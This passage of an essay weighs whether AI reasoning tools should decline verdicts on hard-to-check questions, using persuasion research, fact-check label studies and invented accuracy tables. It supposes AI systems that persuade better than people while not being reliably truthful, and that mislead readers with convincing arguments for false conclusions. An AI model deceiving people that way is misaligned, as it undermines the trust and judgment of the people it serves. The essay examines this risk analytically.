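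*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that highly persuasive AI could do the same to arguments in general. Its premises are that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. If both are right, people will often encounter excellent arguments for false conclusions, and finding an argument convincing will stop being a good reason to accept its conclusion.

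Suppose advocates can find a convincing argument for 80% of true conclusions but only 20% of false ones. An undecided reader who sees a convincing argument should then become 80% confident in its conclusion. If AI systems raise the share for false conclusions to 80% too, the same argument should leave the reader at 50%, even though nobody has offered evidence that the conclusion is false and the argument may be sound.

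The persuasion experiments described earlier give the first premise some support, since AI systems have already out-argued elite debaters in text conversations. They give less indication of how far the undercutting would go. In the conspiracy theory experiments, a rule requiring accuracy cut the false side's influence by more than half, so a reader who knew that an AI followed such a rule would still have some reason to take its arguments seriously.

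If a tool without a limit gave the councillor an eloquent case for its verdict on the six-year forecast, the eloquence would be weak evidence that the verdict was right. A certificate would be stronger evidence, because the councillor could rely on a check that would fail if the claim were false. The tool's past accuracy would also still be evidence, because it doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the argument. The paper is therefore a good reason for tools not to present arguments as proof on hard questions, but a weaker reason for them to stay silent, because the lobbyist's AI will keep producing convincing arguments whatever the councillor's tool does.

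The paper also warns that persuasive AI could intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to. A councillor who dislikes the charge could ask for a case against it and get one too good to refute. People might use a tool that gives verdicts on hard questions in the same way if rewording the question changed the verdict.

Even an unbiased tool could put too much influence in one place. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna thinks some worries about persuasive AI are overblown. His main concern is that a few powerful actors may come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political issues. A company whose tool gave millions of people the same reasons for or against congestion charges would have that kind of dominance. Keeping its tool out of hard-to-check questions would take that company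 out of the market, but its competitors could stay in.

### People will ask something else

A councillor who gets no verdict from a limited tool can paste the analysis into a general chatbot and get an answer within a minute. The chatbot may be no better at detecting obfuscated arguments, and its makers may never have measured how often it fails. If so, the limit has led the councillor to switch to a tool whose makers were less careful.

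Forethought similarly argued that some tool will get the advantage of being early, so it might be bad if the people most worried about trust lock-in stayed out. Likewise, if cautious developers avoid moral and long-range questions, people will form their habits on those questions by using products from developers who were not cautious.

Supporters of the limit can reply that it restricts only verdicts. The tool could still show the councillor how other cities fared and which assumptions the forecast depends on. That may be enough for a councillor who has an afternoon to study the question, but someone who wants a quick answer will probably prefer the chatbot. The limit would work better if the chatbots adopted it too, but a company has little commercial reason to make its product decline popular questions.

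### Attention moves to what can be checked

Limiting tools to easily checked questions could also change what people argue about. If a tool can settle whether another city collected $38 million or $40 million, journalists will have an easy story about an advocate who got the figure wrong, but no such story about whether the charge is fair to low-income drivers. Advocates would also have a reason to make their claims harder to check. A mayor could avoid the risk of a bad verdict by promising that the charge will pay off "in the long run" instead of promising that it will cover its costs by 2028.

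Community Notes shows that a tool's coverage can end up concentrated on subjects that matter less, though the analogy is only partial. *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, examined notes on roughly 27,000 posts. About half of the notes concerned soft news, such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. The cause was the need for agreement between camps, not the effort of checking. The analysis also measured where the notes were, not whether readers' attention followed them.

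In a 2024 post for Forethought, Finnveden described a larger version of this imbalance, between AI that helps people build new technologies and AI that helps them understand and predict the world. Building usually provides faster feedback. It is easier to tell whether a company has developed a powerful technology than whether it has correctly forecast that releasing the technology would cause an irreversible catastrophe. If reasoning aids stayed out of questions with poor feedback, people would get more and more help building such technologies and little help deciding whether to release them.

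He also thinks that most of the risk of human extinction comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want a catastrophe, but many may underestimate how likely one is. If he is right, improving judgment on a few long-range questions could matter more than improving it on thousands of checkable ones. This doesn't show that a tool would improve that judgment, and a confident wrong verdict on the same questions could do as much damage as a right one would prevent.

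Waiting until the tools are reliable could also reduce support for them. Finnveden suggests that people are more willing to invest in a new method while they still expect it to support their own views. Once a method's results contradict a political party's views, that party has a reason to oppose it. If people began using a tool on moral and political questions only after years of development, everyone might already have chosen sides about it.

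### Unmarked claims gain credibility

Warnings on some false headlines can make headlines without warnings more believable. This implied truth effect can come from rational reasoning. Pennycook and colleagues modeled a reader who knows that fact-checkers examine some headlines and attach warnings to those they find false. A headline without a warning is either unchecked or verified, so the reader should consider it somewhat more likely to be true than before.

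They then ran two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Some participants saw half of the false headlines with a tag marking them as disputed by fact-checkers. The tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, while the average for false headlines without a tag rose from 0.220 to 0.229. That rise is tiny, but the overall increase for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the decrease for tagged ones. When asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% of participants said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

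In the second experiment, 1,568 people who shared political content online said whether they would share each headline. Three quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp that was hard to miss.

| Headline | Would share, no stamps in use | Would share, stamps in use |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

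The stamps did more good than harm. A participant who saw 16 false headlines would have shared about 4.8 if none were stamped and 3.4 if 12 were. But if both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would increase the number that people shared. The effects probably wouldn't stay the same, because readers who know that fact-checkers examine few headlines have less reason to trust the unmarked ones.

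Readers in this experiment were right to trust unstamped headlines more, since 16 of the 20 were true, compared with half of the full set. But when a limited tool leaves a claim unmarked, that isn't evidence that the claim is true, because the missing mark depends on the type of question and not on the result of a check. Readers who trusted the claim more because it was unmarked would be mistaken, and their mistake would help whoever made the claim.

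Limited tools can largely avoid the implied truth effect if they endorse true claims as well as rejecting false ones. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" stamps, the effect reversed slightly, and people became less willing to share unmarked headlines than if there had been no stamps at all. But a sound six-year forecast could then lose credibility merely because it is the only unmarked claim on the page.

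Other research finds effects on claims that carry no warning. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, reviews work by Hoes and colleagues in which three methods of fighting misinformation made people less likely to believe it but also more suspicious of authentic information. DeVerna and colleagues found that people believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them, and believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false.

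A limited tool need not withhold verdicts it can support. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. According to a summary of the research, *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024), labels reduced belief in false posts and willingness to share them, even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. Those experiments labeled a high proportion of the false posts, whereas a tool that stayed out of most political claims would label far fewer.

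### An invented example

To compare the arguments on both sides with invented numbers, suppose a reader meets 100 claims, of which 40 are checkable and 60 are too hard to check. The tool is right on 95% of the checkable claims. On the hard ones, it is right 80% of the time if the arguments it reads are honest and 45% if they are hostile (built to mislead). Readers without a tool are right on 60% of the hard claims. Readers adopt the tool's verdict whenever it gives one.

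| Policy | Correct on the 40 checkable claims | Correct on the 60 hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, all arguments honest | 38 | 48 | 86 |
| No limit, all arguments hostile | 38 | 27 | 65 |
| Limit | 38 | 36 | 74 |

The limit results in 12 fewer correct beliefs if everyone is honest and 9 more if everyone is hostile. If a share *h* of the hard cases is hostile, the tool gets 80 − 35*h* percent of them right. This is below the readers' 60% when *h* is larger than 20/35, or about 57%, so with these numbers the limit is worth having only if most of the hard cases are hostile.

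That threshold is sensitive to the assumptions, especially to what readers do without a verdict.

| Change to the example | Total with the limit | The limit wins when the hostile share is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 57% |
| Hostile arguments lower the tool's accuracy to 30% | 74 | 40% |
| Readers alone are right 50% of the time on hard claims | 68 | 86% |
| Hostile arguments lower readers' accuracy from 60% to 50% | 68 to 74 | 80% |
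| Readers ask a chatbot that is right 75% of the time with honest arguments and 40% with hostile ones | 62 to 83 | Never |

The fourth row is more realistic than the original example, where hostile arguments fool the tool but don't affect unaided readers. The last row shows why the chatbot objection is so serious, since if people replace the tool with something slightly worse, the limit does harm however many hostile arguments there are. Anyone proposing a limit should find out what users do when the tool declines to answer.

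The example also assumes that readers adopt the tool's verdicts, which they may not. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's mostly accurate fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, although fact-checks written by people did. If readers ignore many of the verdicts, the tool's benefits and harms both shrink.

### What the example leaves out

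Counting each reader's correct beliefs ignores that readers with the same tool make the same mistakes. When 57% of hard cases are hostile, people are right about 60% of the hard claims with or without the tool. But suppose an 11-member council votes on a hard claim. If each member is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If all 11 adopt the tool's verdict, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Measured by the council's decisions, keeping the tool out of hard questions gives better results once about 13% of the hard cases are hostile. Real councillors read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so they are not independent, and their threshold should lie between 13% and 57%. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, likewise treat AI as a danger to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs.

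The example also gives every claim the same importance, but people who build misleading arguments will choose their targets. Suppose that eight of the 60 hard claims each matter ten times as much as the others, and that hostile advocates attack only those eight. Only 13% of the hard cases are then hostile, far below the original threshold, but they account for 61% of the total importance, so the limit does better. The councillor's forecast could well be one of the eight, since a company that stands to gain millions from the charge can afford to commission a very good argument.

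Finally, readers may carry their trust from easy questions to hard ones. Someone who has seen the tool get 95% of checkable claims right may be 95% confident in its verdict on the six-year forecast. The example counts only whether a belief is correct, not how firmly the reader holds it. The Brier score, which penalizes misplaced confidence, gives a different threshold. If readers are 95% sure of every verdict on a hard claim, the tool must be right at least 74% of the time, or they will score worse than readers who rely on their own judgment and are 60% sure. By this measure, limiting the tool to checkable questions gives better results once about 18% of the hard cases are hostile.

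A limit may not stop this transfer of trust if the same company also makes a chatbot that answers everything. Finnveden proposed an experiment that could help detect the harm. Researchers would let people talk to an AI about one set of questions, then test them on related questions. If they did worse than people who had not talked to the AI, that would suggest the AI had misled them, even if each of its answers had looked fine. The test questions need known answers, so for six-year forecasts the researchers would have to use forecasts made at least six years ago.
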